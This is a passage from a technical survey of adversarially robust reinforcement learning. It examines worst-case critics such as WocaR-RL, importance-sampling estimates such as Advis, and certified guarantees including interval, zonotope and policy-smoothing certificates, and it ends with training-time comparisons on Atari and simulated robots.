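$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{est}} = \frac1N\sum_t \left(r_t + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \hat{\mathcal A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline Q_\phi(s_{t+1},\hat a) - \underline Q_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal A}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the set from the bounds. The steps come from the agent's normal, unattacked experience, and they can be old, because the current policy affects the target only through the set. This does leave a gap. The critic can learn what it costs to step onto the bomb only if the agent has at some point done so, or something similar, while exploring. Otherwise the network has to extrapolate.

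The policy then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-attack value, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{wst}} = -\frac1N\sum_t\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_t)\,\underline Q_\phi(s_t,a).$$

The PPO version adds the worst-attack value of the action taken, multiplied by a weight $\kappa$, to the advantage. The weight rises from zero to 0.8 during training, or to 0.5 on Ant. The DQN version uses a separate network to choose actions, and that network's training target mixes the ordinary and worst-attack values of the next state. The weight on the worst-attack value stays at zero for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5. The published pseudocode swaps the two weights, probably by mistake, so training would begin with the worst-attack values alone. In the bomb example, an equal mix gives the short route a value of 0 and the detour 7.29. The agent takes the detour whenever the weight on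 the worst-attack value is above 0.095.

Liang and colleagues tried 40 weights between 0 and 1 on three robots. Higher weights raised the reward under attack but lowered it without an attack.

### The search that remains in continuous control

With discrete actions, finding the minimum takes one comparison per action. A robot's action is a vector of real numbers, so WocaR-PPO searches a box of actions for the worst one, using 50 steps of gradient descent on the critic. This is easier than searching for an altered observation, because the box has only a few dimensions and is usually small. The search still took 18 per cent of the training time.

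The search also weakens the lower-bound argument. The target is too high if the search stops short of the minimum and too low if the bounds are loose, and it isn't possible to tell from the critic's output which error is larger. Nakanishi and colleagues describe this part of the method as heuristic and note that nobody had shown it working with continuous-action algorithms that reuse old data. Their own attacker picks a probability distribution over altered observations and is penalized for departing from a uniform one. The attack is close to random noise when the penalty is large and close to the worst case when it is small. This needs no verified bounds, but it replaces the strict worst case with a softer version.

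The operator also works for other kinds of attack. If the attacker changes the agent's actions directly, the reachable set is the set of allowed substitutes, and there is no network to bound. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proves the contraction property for that case, also without training an attacker. *TCRL* (2026) applies the same construction to agents that must keep a running cost low under attacks linked from one step to the next.

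### Which states deserve the most smoothing

A policy that reacts strongly to small changes has a large reachable set, and its worst-attack value is low whatever route it takes. WocaR-RL therefore keeps the SA penalty but multiplies it at each state by an importance weight,

$$w(s) = \max_{a} Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^\pi(s,a),$$

which is the difference between the best and the worst thing the agent could do there. Beside the bomb the weight is $10 - (-10) = 20$. In an open field, where every direction leads home about equally fast, it is close to zero. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found that the highest weights went to states with the ball near the agent's paddle. PPO has no action-value network, so WocaR-PPO uses the other form of the weight, given in the previous section.

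This weighting doesn't depend on the rest of the method. Adding it to SA-PPO made the agents more robust on all four robots tested.

### WocaR-RL's own results

Liang and colleagues tested the agents on four robots with five attacks, including 100 trained attackers each for SA-RL and PA-AD. The table lists the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging of the five.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR-PPO |
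|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO earns the highest reward under attack on every robot, although its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant is smaller than the variation between episodes. It also needed fewer training steps than PA-ATLA. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues interpret the hopping as a sign that PA-ATLA agents adapt too closely to the attacker they train with.

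The Atari results are better evidence that planning ahead matters, because they include both a one-step attack (PGD) and an attacker that plans (PA-AD). On RoadRunner with a radius of 3/255, RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN scored about the same under PGD, at 38,576 and 38,720, but fell to 1,290 and 8,239 under PA-AD. On BankHeist, they scored 1,176 and 1,214 under PGD, and 508 and 754 under PA-AD. Still, WocaR-DQN lost more than four fifths of its normal RoadRunner score to PA-AD.

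Liang and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the reward under PA-AD during training. The two rose and fell together on Walker2d and Ant. Because training rescales the rewards, the values aren't directly comparable, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimates are lower bounds.

The released code differs from the published method. Andam and colleagues found that it leaves out the importance weights and computes the reachable set with a fixed radius of 0.01 on every robot, while the attacks use radii of 0.05 to 0.15. A set computed for 0.01 need not contain all the actions an attacker can cause at 0.15, so the lower-bound argument fails. If the published scores came from this code, they are evidence that some pessimism about future steps helps, but not that bounds at the full radius help.

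### Re-weighting experience already collected

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published Advis, a method for estimating the return under attack without a second critic. It combines RADIAL's bounds with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate how one policy would perform from runs collected by another. Importance sampling multiplies each run's return by the ratio of the run's probability under the policy being evaluated to its probability under the policy that collected it.

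Advis takes its worst-case probabilities $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ from RADIAL's loss for PPO. The weight of a run up to step $t$, and the estimate from $N$ runs of length $T$, are

$$\rho_t(\tau) = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}_\theta(a_k|s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k|s_k)},\qquad \hat J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \rho_{T-1}(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

The one-joint robot from the section on losses had a factor of 0.67 for a good action and 1.35 for a bad one. A run with two good actions and one bad one has a weight of $0.67 \times 0.67 \times 1.35 \approx 0.61$. RADIAL applies these factors to each step separately, while Advis multiplies them along the run, so its estimate can reflect a series of small pushes that add up.

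However, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ isn't quite a policy. RADIAL finds the worst case for each action separately, so the probabilities need not add up to one, and there may be no single attacker that could produce them all. Andam and colleagues call the estimators unbiased or consistent, but this holds for the return of a real worst-case policy only if $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ approximates that policy well.

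### The variance problem

A weight that multiplies many factors quickly becomes extreme. A hundred factors of 0.67 multiply to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and a hundred of 1.35 to about $10^{13}$, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

This can happen even with a single risky step. Suppose the agent on the short route hits the bomb in 1 per cent of its normal runs, and an attacker can raise this to 50 per cent. Ignoring discounting, the true attacked return is 0. Each run that hits the bomb has a weight of 50 and each safe run about 0.5, so the estimate from 100 runs depends on how many hit the bomb.

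| Runs that hit the bomb | Chance of this | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | −5.1 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 6% | −10.1 | −5.1 |

The ordinary estimate falls by 5 with each extra hit, and three hits put it below the worst return possible for any run. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps it within the range of the observed returns. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the number of runs grows. Neither estimate reflects the bomb if no run has hit it.

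Advis uses several remedies. The radius starts at zero and reaches its full value after 75 per cent of training, so the worst-case probabilities stay close to the normal ones while the policy is still sensitive to small changes. Each reward can also have its own weight, built only from the actions up to that step, since later actions can't affect a reward already received. Combining this with the weighted estimate gives

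$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_t(\tau_i)\, r_t^i}{\sum_j \rho_t(\tau_j)},$$

where $r_t^i$ is the reward at step $t$ of run $i$. In tests against learned attackers, this version varied much less than the others, and both weighted versions generally gave more robust agents than the unweighted one.

Advis also splits the runs into short windows and computes the weights within each, which limits the number of factors. Damage that appears after a window ends is then not counted, which weakens the claim that the method covers the long run. Andam and colleagues include an option to carry the weights over from the previous window, and they also cap very large weights.

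They tried three losses based on the estimate. One maximises the estimated attacked return, another penalises the squared difference between the normal and attacked returns, and the last penalises the difference only when the attacked return is lower. None was best on every robot. An agent can minimise either difference loss by doing equally badly with and without an attack, so both rely on the ordinary PPO loss to keep the normal return high.

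### Why combining the losses helps

Andam and colleagues also studied the performance gap $J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})$, the return that an agent loses to the strongest attacker. In the SA bound on this gap, their corrected constant of $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ has two parts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with rewards of magnitude at most 1, 200 comes from changed actions earning different rewards in the same states. The other 19,800 comes from drift, meaning that the attacked agent ends up in different states. Zhang and colleagues had left out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first part, which made it 2 instead of 200 and the total 19,802. The correction is small because drift accounts for 99 per cent of the constant, which is also why a limit on single steps gives so little information about the return.

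The section on losses gave the corresponding bound for RADIAL, in which the SA term covers the drift. Andam and colleagues derive a similar bound for WocaR-RL:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\left[A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\right] + \frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\right].$$

Here $A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the worst-attack advantage, which is the worst-attack value of an action minus that of the state. Both averages are over the states that the unattacked agent visits. This bound is a rearrangement of the SA bound, although Andam and colleagues present it as the reason to combine WocaR-RL with the SA penalty. By a standard identity, the first term on the right equals minus the gap, so moving it to the left and dividing by two gives the SA bound.

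Another inequality in the same paper explains the combination better. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy before an update and $\pi$ the policy after it. Then

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) - J(\pi_k^{\mathrm{wc}}) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi_k}_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\right] - C\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\right] - \gamma C\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\right],$$

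where $C = 2\max|A^{\pi_k}_{\mathrm{wc}}|/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the averages run over states that the old policy visits. The left-hand side is the improvement in the attacked return. The first term on the right is the WocaR objective, which rewards the new policy for choosing actions that hold up under attack. But an attacker can stop the agent from taking the actions it has chosen, and the SA term subtracts for that. The last term limits the size of the update, which PPO's clipping already does roughly. The WocaR objective on its own therefore guarantees nothing about the attacked return if the policy is easy to push off course.

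Andam and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained WocaR-RL with and without the SA penalty and attacked each agent with 2,328 learned attackers. The table shows the return without an attack and under the strongest attacker.

| Task | WocaR-RL alone | WocaR-RL with SA penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,786 / 4,397 |
| Hopper | 3,317 / 596 | 3,147 / 1,151 |
| Walker2d | 6,403 / 185 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

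Liang and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. In their tests, WocaR-PPO without the smoothness penalty still did better than the ATLA agents, and they attributed this mainly to the worst-attack objective. The two studies used different code, network designs and numbers of attackers, any of which could explain the disagreement. The 2026 tests use far more attackers, so their low scores for WocaR-RL alone are hard to attribute to weak testing, although a poor re-implementation could also explain them.

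The inequality is less successful as a training objective. RaC-Mono, an algorithm by Andam and colleagues, is designed to keep the inequality's right-hand side above zero at every update, and it adjusts the weight of the robust terms automatically. Under the strongest attacker, it scored slightly higher than WocaR-RL with the SA penalty on HalfCheetah (4,670) and Hopper (1,157), but much lower on Walker2d (1,603 against 4,444).

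## What a guarantee covers: one step or a whole episode

The worst-attack value from the previous section is a learned estimate, so it carries no guarantee. Verified bounds do carry one, but only for a single state, and an episode can last thousands of steps. Three claims about an agent sound alike but differ greatly in strength:

1. The action at this state cannot change. This is what it means for the state to be certified.
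2. The return of this episode cannot fall below a number $b$. This holds for one starting state and one sequence of chance events, whatever the attacker does.
3. The expected return cannot fall below $b$. This is an average over starting states and chance events, again for every allowed attacker.

A lower bound on the return of every episode also holds for the expected return, but individual episodes can fall below a bound that covers only the expected return. For example, an agent that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and −10 in the tenth has an expected return of 8. A guarantee about actions doesn't involve rewards, so deriving a guarantee about returns from it takes an extra argument.

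### When every state on the run is certified

Suppose that the environment is deterministic, the agent always plays its greedy action, and bounds certify every state $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ that the agent visits in a run without an attack. Then, by induction, no attack can change the episode. The attacked episode starts in $s_0$, because an observation attack leaves the true state alone. If it has reached $s_t$, the agent takes the same action as in the clean run, whatever observation from $B(s_t)$ the attacker reports, so the environment gives the same reward and moves to $s_{t+1}$. The two episodes therefore agree at every step and have the same return.

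Certifying an episode this way takes only one set of bounds per step. Zhang and colleagues did it for Pong, certifying every frame of their relaxation-trained agent's games, so its perfect score is guaranteed at a radius of 1/255. If the environment has random events that don't depend on what the agent sees, the proof still works for each fixed sequence of events. But another sequence leads to other states, which need their own checks, so checking one unperturbed run certifies only that episode.

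A single uncertified state breaks the proof from that point on. The agent may take a different action there and never reach the remaining states of the clean run, so their certificates no longer help. If bounds certify only the first $k$ states, the first $k$ rewards are still guaranteed. In a run of 1,000 steps, an attack on an uncertified state at the last step can therefore change only the last reward, while an attack at the first step can change all of them.

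### Following every branch

Extending the guarantee past an uncertified state requires following every action that the bounds cannot rule out. If $m$ actions remain at each such state, the run splits into $m$ branches each time, so $n$ uncertified states on every branch give up to $m^n$ trajectories. With 20 uncertified states, two possible actions at each give about a million trajectories, and all 18 Atari actions give about $10^{25}$. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a "certified reward" is impossible to obtain for most tasks.

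Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total reward over all these branches the absolute worst-case reward (AWC). If the agent and environment are deterministic, AWC is a lower bound on the attacked return, although loose bounds can make it lower than the actual worst case.

Two measures avoid the branching. Zhang and colleagues' action certification rate (ACR) is the share of actions in a run that the bounds certify. It doesn't account for rewards or for where in the run the uncertified actions occur. Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), introduced earlier, follows a single branch by always playing the possible action that the agent rates lowest.

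The bomb example shows how the greedy choice can go wrong. At the fork, the agent values the short route at 9 and the detour at 7.29. Suppose the bounds can rule out neither route. GWC then takes the detour because the agent rates it lower, and the agent gets home and earns 10. The strongest attacker would leave the agent on the short route and turn it onto the bomb one step later, for a reward of −10. AWC follows both routes and finds the −10. GWC can therefore exceed the true worst case, so it is not a guaranteed lower bound on the reward.

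Oikarinen and colleagues tested how often this matters on the first 80 frames of Freeway. AWC used a depth-first search to check whether every possible sequence of actions earned at least one point. At radii of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 (presumably in units of 1/255), GWC and AWC agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the other three GWC was too high. ACR tracked AWC less closely. The test is mild because the outcome is only yes or no, and 80 frames of one game leave little time for an action to do harm later.

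Their full-length results at a radius of 1/255 show how far ACR and GWC can diverge.

| Game and agent | ACR | GWC | Score under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 60.2% | 0 | 44,300 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 99.4% | 45,770 | 44,445 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 89.4% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 100% | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 99.8% | 33.3 | 33.4 |

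On Pong, RADIAL-DQN has a perfect GWC even though a tenth of its actions are uncertified, so those actions hardly affect its score. On Freeway, the agent with the lower ACR has the higher GWC. On RoadRunner, the bounds certify most of SA-DQN's actions and PGD barely lowers its score, but its GWC is zero. Its true worst-case score could be almost anywhere between zero and 44,300.

### CAROL: intervals through a learned model

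Following branches is impossible when actions are continuous, because an uncertified state then has infinitely many possible actions. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, push one interval through the whole episode instead. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values rather than on single values. Their method, CAROL, also needs to know how the environment responds to a set of actions, so it trains a neural network to predict the next state and the reward. It then computes a worst case like this:

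1. Draw a starting state and fix the random noise for the whole run.
2. Widen a copy of the state's interval by the radius $\epsilon$, to cover everything the attacker can report.
3. Pass this copy through the policy to get an interval of actions.
4. Pass the state and action intervals through the learned model, and widen the result by the model's measured error. This gives intervals for the reward and the next state.
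5. Add up the rewards and return to step 2.

The lower end of the total is the worst case for that draw of the noise. Its average over many draws is a lower bound on the expected return, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could do at least as much damage as one who didn't.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the state is a single number that starts at 1. The action equals the observed state, the reward is the state plus the action, and the next state is that same sum plus zero-mean noise. Ignoring the noise, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the first action lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$, so the first reward and the next state both lie in $[1.5, 2.5]$. The second observation then lies in $[1, 3]$ and the second reward in $[2.5, 5.5]$. The total reward over the two steps lies in $[4, 8]$, so the guaranteed expected return is 4, compared with 6 without an attack.

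The example also shows why long episodes are hard to certify. The half-width of the state's interval is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two and 511.5 after ten. An attacker can actually cause that much drift here. With neural networks, loose bounds widen the interval further.

During training, CAROL uses the learned model to compute the normal and worst-case returns over a short horizon. It penalises the policy when the difference between them exceeds a limit, and keeps increasing the weight of the penalty while the difference stays above that limit. Training uses IBP, and the final certificates use CROWN.

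Because the model is learned, the guarantee is probabilistic. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected return $R$ under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}} - \left(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right)C.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average worst case from $N$ runs of $T$ steps, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of those worst cases, $\delta_E$ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its measured limit, and $C$ is a constant. Yang and colleagues used $\delta_E = 0.1$, which makes the last term $0.65C$ after ten steps and $0.88C$ after twenty. They reported $\hat R$ as the certified score without subtracting either term. The theorem also assumes that the model is equally reliable at every state and action, but an attack may push a robot into states that the training data didn't cover.

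The certificates are modest in practice. Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots at radii of 0.05 to 0.075 but certified them at 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. Even so, the guarantee was already poor at 10 steps on Ant and 20 on HalfCheetah, while a full episode lasts up to 1,000. CAROL's certified returns were still consistently higher than those of SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which train only for robustness at single steps.

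Training for the certificate didn't reduce performance much under an ordinary attack. When the attacker looked for the observation that most changes the action, CAROL scored 3,962 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,410 for RADIAL-PPO and 3,232 for SA-PPO. On Walker2d, CAROL scored 3,774, while SA-PPO scored 4,444. Yang and colleagues did not test learned adversaries.

### Sets of observations through the actor and the critic

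Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes instead of intervals, which keeps track of how quantities depend on each other. A zonotope is a centre $c$ plus a combination of fixed directions, the columns of a matrix $G$, with every coefficient between −1 and 1:

$$\mathcal Z = \{\, c + G\beta \;:\; \beta \in [-1,1]^q \,\}.$$

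In the two-action network at $\epsilon = 0.08$, the inputs are $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.08\beta_1$ and $x_2 = 0.2 + 0.08\beta_2$. Both hidden units depend on the same $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so their terms combine to give $Q_A = 1.3 + 0.24\beta_1 - 0.08\beta_2$. Its half-width is 0.32, the same as with linear relaxation.

The method extends DDPG, the continuous-control algorithm mentioned earlier. It passes the whole set of possible observations through the actor to get a set of actions, and then passes both sets through the critic. The critic's loss is

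$$\tfrac12 (c_Q - y)^2 + \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\ln(\text{diameter of the output set}),$$

where $c_Q$ is the centre of the critic's output set, $y$ is the ordinary training target and $\eta$ is a weight. The actor's update has a similar penalty on the size of its action set. Because of the logarithm, halving the diameter lowers the loss by the same amount however wide the set is. The logarithm also has no lower limit, so only the ordinary part of the training stops the actor from giving the same action everywhere.

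This training makes the agent easier to verify. The guarantee comes afterwards from reachability tools, which compute every state that the agent and the system can reach together and require a mathematical model of the system. Wendl and colleagues report that these tools could verify their agents for input perturbations up to nine times larger than for agents from standard reinforcement learning. In a navigation task, the standard agent's possible paths hit an obstacle, while the tools could prove that the set-trained agent avoids it. Nine is the largest factor, and the comparison is with an undefended agent, so it doesn't measure the gain over other robust training methods.

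### Certifying safety instead of reward

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that a certificate should cover safety rather than reward, because attacks are rare and during one it matters more that a car doesn't crash than that it arrives on time. Their certificate gives a perturbation radius within which no attack can bring the agent into an unsafe state over a fixed number of steps.

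The agent has a perception network, which predicts the true state, such as the positions of nearby cars, from an image, and a Q-network, which picks an action from that prediction. Wu and colleagues call the training partially supervised because it assumes the true state is available during training, as it would be in a simulator. The certificate also requires a deterministic environment that can be simulated from any state.

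The TASC algorithm tries a list of increasing radii. At each step, it bounds the perception network's output, bounds the action values over the resulting box of predicted states, and keeps every action that the bounds can't rule out. It simulates each of these actions and follows the branches one by one. If it reaches an unsafe state, it stops and returns the previous radius. At each larger radius, it keeps the old tree and explores only the newly possible actions.

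TASC performs the search that AWC requires, but over only 5, 10 or 15 steps. On three simulated driving tasks, it explored less than 5 per cent of the full tree at 5 steps and less than 0.01 per cent at 10 steps. The radius it returns is never too large, but loose bounds can make it too small.

Neither training without a defence nor adversarial training with PGD gave meaningful safety certificates. Combining the RADIAL loss for the whole agent with a bound-based loss for the perception network gave the best balance of normal reward and certified safety. RADIAL alone was the best method in some cases and did poorly in others.

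### Certificates for a policy with added noise

All these methods need bounds on the network, which loosen as the network and the horizon grow. Policy smoothing (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) needs no such bounds. At every step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation before it acts. The certificate is a lower bound on the expected return of this noisy agent, not of the same network without the noise.

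The attacker has one budget for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$, the attacker must keep $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \tau$, but can spend the budget on any steps and can react to what has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues proved that it is enough to consider an attacker who spends the entire budget on one coordinate of the first observation. If the noisy agent earns at least $C$ with probability at least $p$ when there is no attack, then under any allowed attack it does so with probability at least

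$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To estimate $p$, the agent plays many noisy episodes. Suppose it plays 1,000 and its lowest return is 100. A standard statistical inequality then gives $p \ge 0.948$ for a return of at least 100, with 99 per cent confidence. If returns can't be negative, the formula then guarantees an expected return of at least about 74 at $\tau = \sigma$, 36 at $\tau = 2\sigma$ and 9 at $\tau = 3\sigma$. Using the higher returns as further thresholds raises these figures, but they still drop quickly as $\tau$ grows. More noise makes the certificate hold for a larger budget, but it makes the agent play worse.

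This budget isn't comparable with the radius $\epsilon$ used elsewhere. A perturbation that changes every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 has a Euclidean length of 0.33, so a budget of $\tau = 1$ allows that attack on only about nine frames.

Earlier work trained such agents simply by adding noise to their observations. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train for a larger certified radius directly. The difficulty is that the radius normally comes from a trial-and-error search, which gives no gradient. They fix a target $\xi$ for the expected return and solve for the radius,

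$$\tau = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(\xi / r_1)\right],$$

where $r_1$ is the lowest sampled return and $p_1$ is the lower bound on the probability of earning at least that much. For the agent above, a target of 50 gives $\tau = 1.63\sigma$. This expression still has no usable gradient, so CAMP trains on a related radius at each single step.

The additional loss can distort the action values that Q-learning depends on. CAMP therefore trains a separate reference network in the ordinary way, and the agent learns to imitate that network's actions while enlarging the radius. Wang and colleagues report certified expected returns up to twice those of earlier training methods. CAMP works only with discrete actions, and the agent still has to act on noisy observations when deployed.

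### Certificates for agents that avoid risk

An expected return hides how often an agent fails badly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, extends smoothing certificates to the exponential utility

$$\frac1\beta \log \mathbb E\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb E[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R],\qquad \beta < 0,$$

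which marks an agent down for variable returns. Suppose that one agent earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and another always earns 8. The first has the higher expected return, 9 against 8. At $\beta = -0.2$ its utility is about 7.5, so the steady agent is better.

The method replaces the set of episodes that an attacker could cause with a larger set that is easier to optimise over, and solves a convex problem with two variables. Its result holds with 99 per cent confidence. The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that an attacker gains nothing by spreading the budget over more steps, but the derivation doesn't prove this for the new objective.

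In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, training with moderate risk aversion raised the certified bounds, even when the certificate was for the ordinary expected return. The bounds rose as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

A machine-maintenance task suggests why risk-averse training can make an agent more robust to false observations. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. The agent then repairs earlier, and a false reading of the wear is less likely to change its decision. If training is too risk-averse, the agent makes unnecessary repairs.

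## How much computation is saved

Robust training involves three kinds of work. The agent has to collect experience, which matters most when the environment is a slow simulator or a physical robot. The computer has to update the networks, which takes longer if every update includes an attack search or a bound calculation. Someone then has to attack the finished agent to test whether the training worked. Published claims of savings concern experience and updates, often without separating them, but testing the agent takes far more computation than either.

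### The claims for Atari

Oikarinen and colleagues trained a RADIAL-DQN agent in 17 hours, compared with 35 hours for SA-DQN on the same hardware. They also describe RADIAL as "roughly 6×" faster to train, but that figure excludes the 6 million steps used to train the ordinary DQN agent from which RADIAL starts. If the robust stage took a sixth of 35 hours, or about 6, then the ordinary stage took about 11. RADIAL is therefore about six times faster for someone who already has a trained agent and about twice as fast for someone starting from scratch. The factor of six slightly overstates the saving, because SA-DQN's 35 hours include 1.5 million ordinary training steps.

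*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* later reported training times of 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN, all for 6 million frames. The SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN times are identical to those Oikarinen and colleagues reported, even though their RADIAL agent trained for 10.5 million steps in total, so these times may not be new measurements.

Part of the speed-up may come from batch size and update frequency rather than from the bounds. Li and colleagues point out that RADIAL trains on batches of 128 stored steps, while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN use 32 or 16. A graphics card processes one large batch faster than several small ones, and RADIAL updates its network only once every eight steps.

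These figures also compare two bounds rather than a bound with a search. The SA-DQN agent already trained on CROWN-IBP, a tighter and slower bound, so the fall from 35 hours to 17 comes from a faster bound and different settings. In the direct comparison described earlier, SA-DQN took about 50 hours with relaxation and 40 with PGD, so training was slower with the bound than with the search.

### Fewer steps on the robots

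For the simulated robots, Liang and colleagues claimed that WocaR-PPO needs about half the training steps and time of PA-ATLA, the strongest competing method. The table gives their training times, with the number of steps in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Hopper, hours | Ant, hours | Hours per million steps (Hopper / Ant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 (2M) | 8.9 (10M) | 1.50 / 0.89 |
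| RADIAL-PPO | 3.2 (4M) | 10.2 (10M) | 0.80 / 1.02 |
| ATLA | 5.6 (5M) | 12.8 (10M) | 1.12 / 1.28 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 (5M) | 12.3 (10M) | 1.04 / 1.23 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2.3 (2M) | 8.7 (7.5M) | 1.15 / 1.16 |

On Hopper, WocaR-PPO finished in 44 per cent of PA-ATLA's time, but it also took only 40 per cent of the steps. A million steps took slightly longer with WocaR-PPO than with PA-ATLA. The saving therefore comes from stopping earlier. On Ant, where WocaR-PPO still needed 7.5 million steps, it saved 29 per cent of the time. (The paper's text says that the Ant run took 4 hours, which contradicts its own table.)

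Whether PA-ATLA needs its extra training steps depends on the robot. When Liang and colleagues stopped it at 2 million steps on Hopper, its return under the strongest attack fell only from 1,529 to 1,458, so it could also have stopped early. On Ant, stopping at 7.5 million steps reduced the return from 2,986 to 1,765, so PA-ATLA does need the longer training, but the measured saving in computation is well under half. The claim that computation is halved is therefore poorly supported on both robots.

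### Timings at equal steps

In 2026, Andam and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library and timed them on HalfCheetah. Every agent used a small network with two layers of 64 neurons and trained for 2 million steps on CPUs. They tested each method on its own, so ATLA and WocaR-RL ran without the smoothness penalty that earlier studies had often added to them. All times are in hours.

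| Method | Total | Collecting experience | Optimisation | Computing bounds (part of optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 | none |
| Advis, comparable batch size | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| SA | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ATLA (SA-ATLA in the paper) | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 | none |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 | none |

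"Equal steps" refers only to the agent's steps. The ATLA attacker collects another 2 million, so ATLA takes twice as long as SA to collect experience. PA-ATLA takes far longer still, probably because its attacker has to compute a gradient through the agent's network at each of its steps.

The three older bound-based methods, SA, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, take about half as long to train as PA-ATLA. Compared with ATLA, SA saves 13 per cent of the training time, RADIAL 5 per cent and WocaR-RL 2 per cent. They also halve the number of environment steps, which could matter a great deal on a physical robot but saves little time on a fast simulator. All three take about twice as long as plain PPO.

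Computing the bounds takes 27 per cent of SA's total time and 28 per cent of RADIAL's. The true share is probably higher, because SA's optimisation takes 0.88 hours longer than PPO's, and its bounds and adversarial loss account for only 0.65 hours of that. The rest is presumably the backward pass through the bounds. Computing bounds takes WocaR-RL almost no time because it does so once per batch of experience, to form the targets for its second critic, whereas SA and RADIAL recompute them at every update. WocaR-RL's extra time presumably goes into training that critic and the 50-step searches for the worst action.

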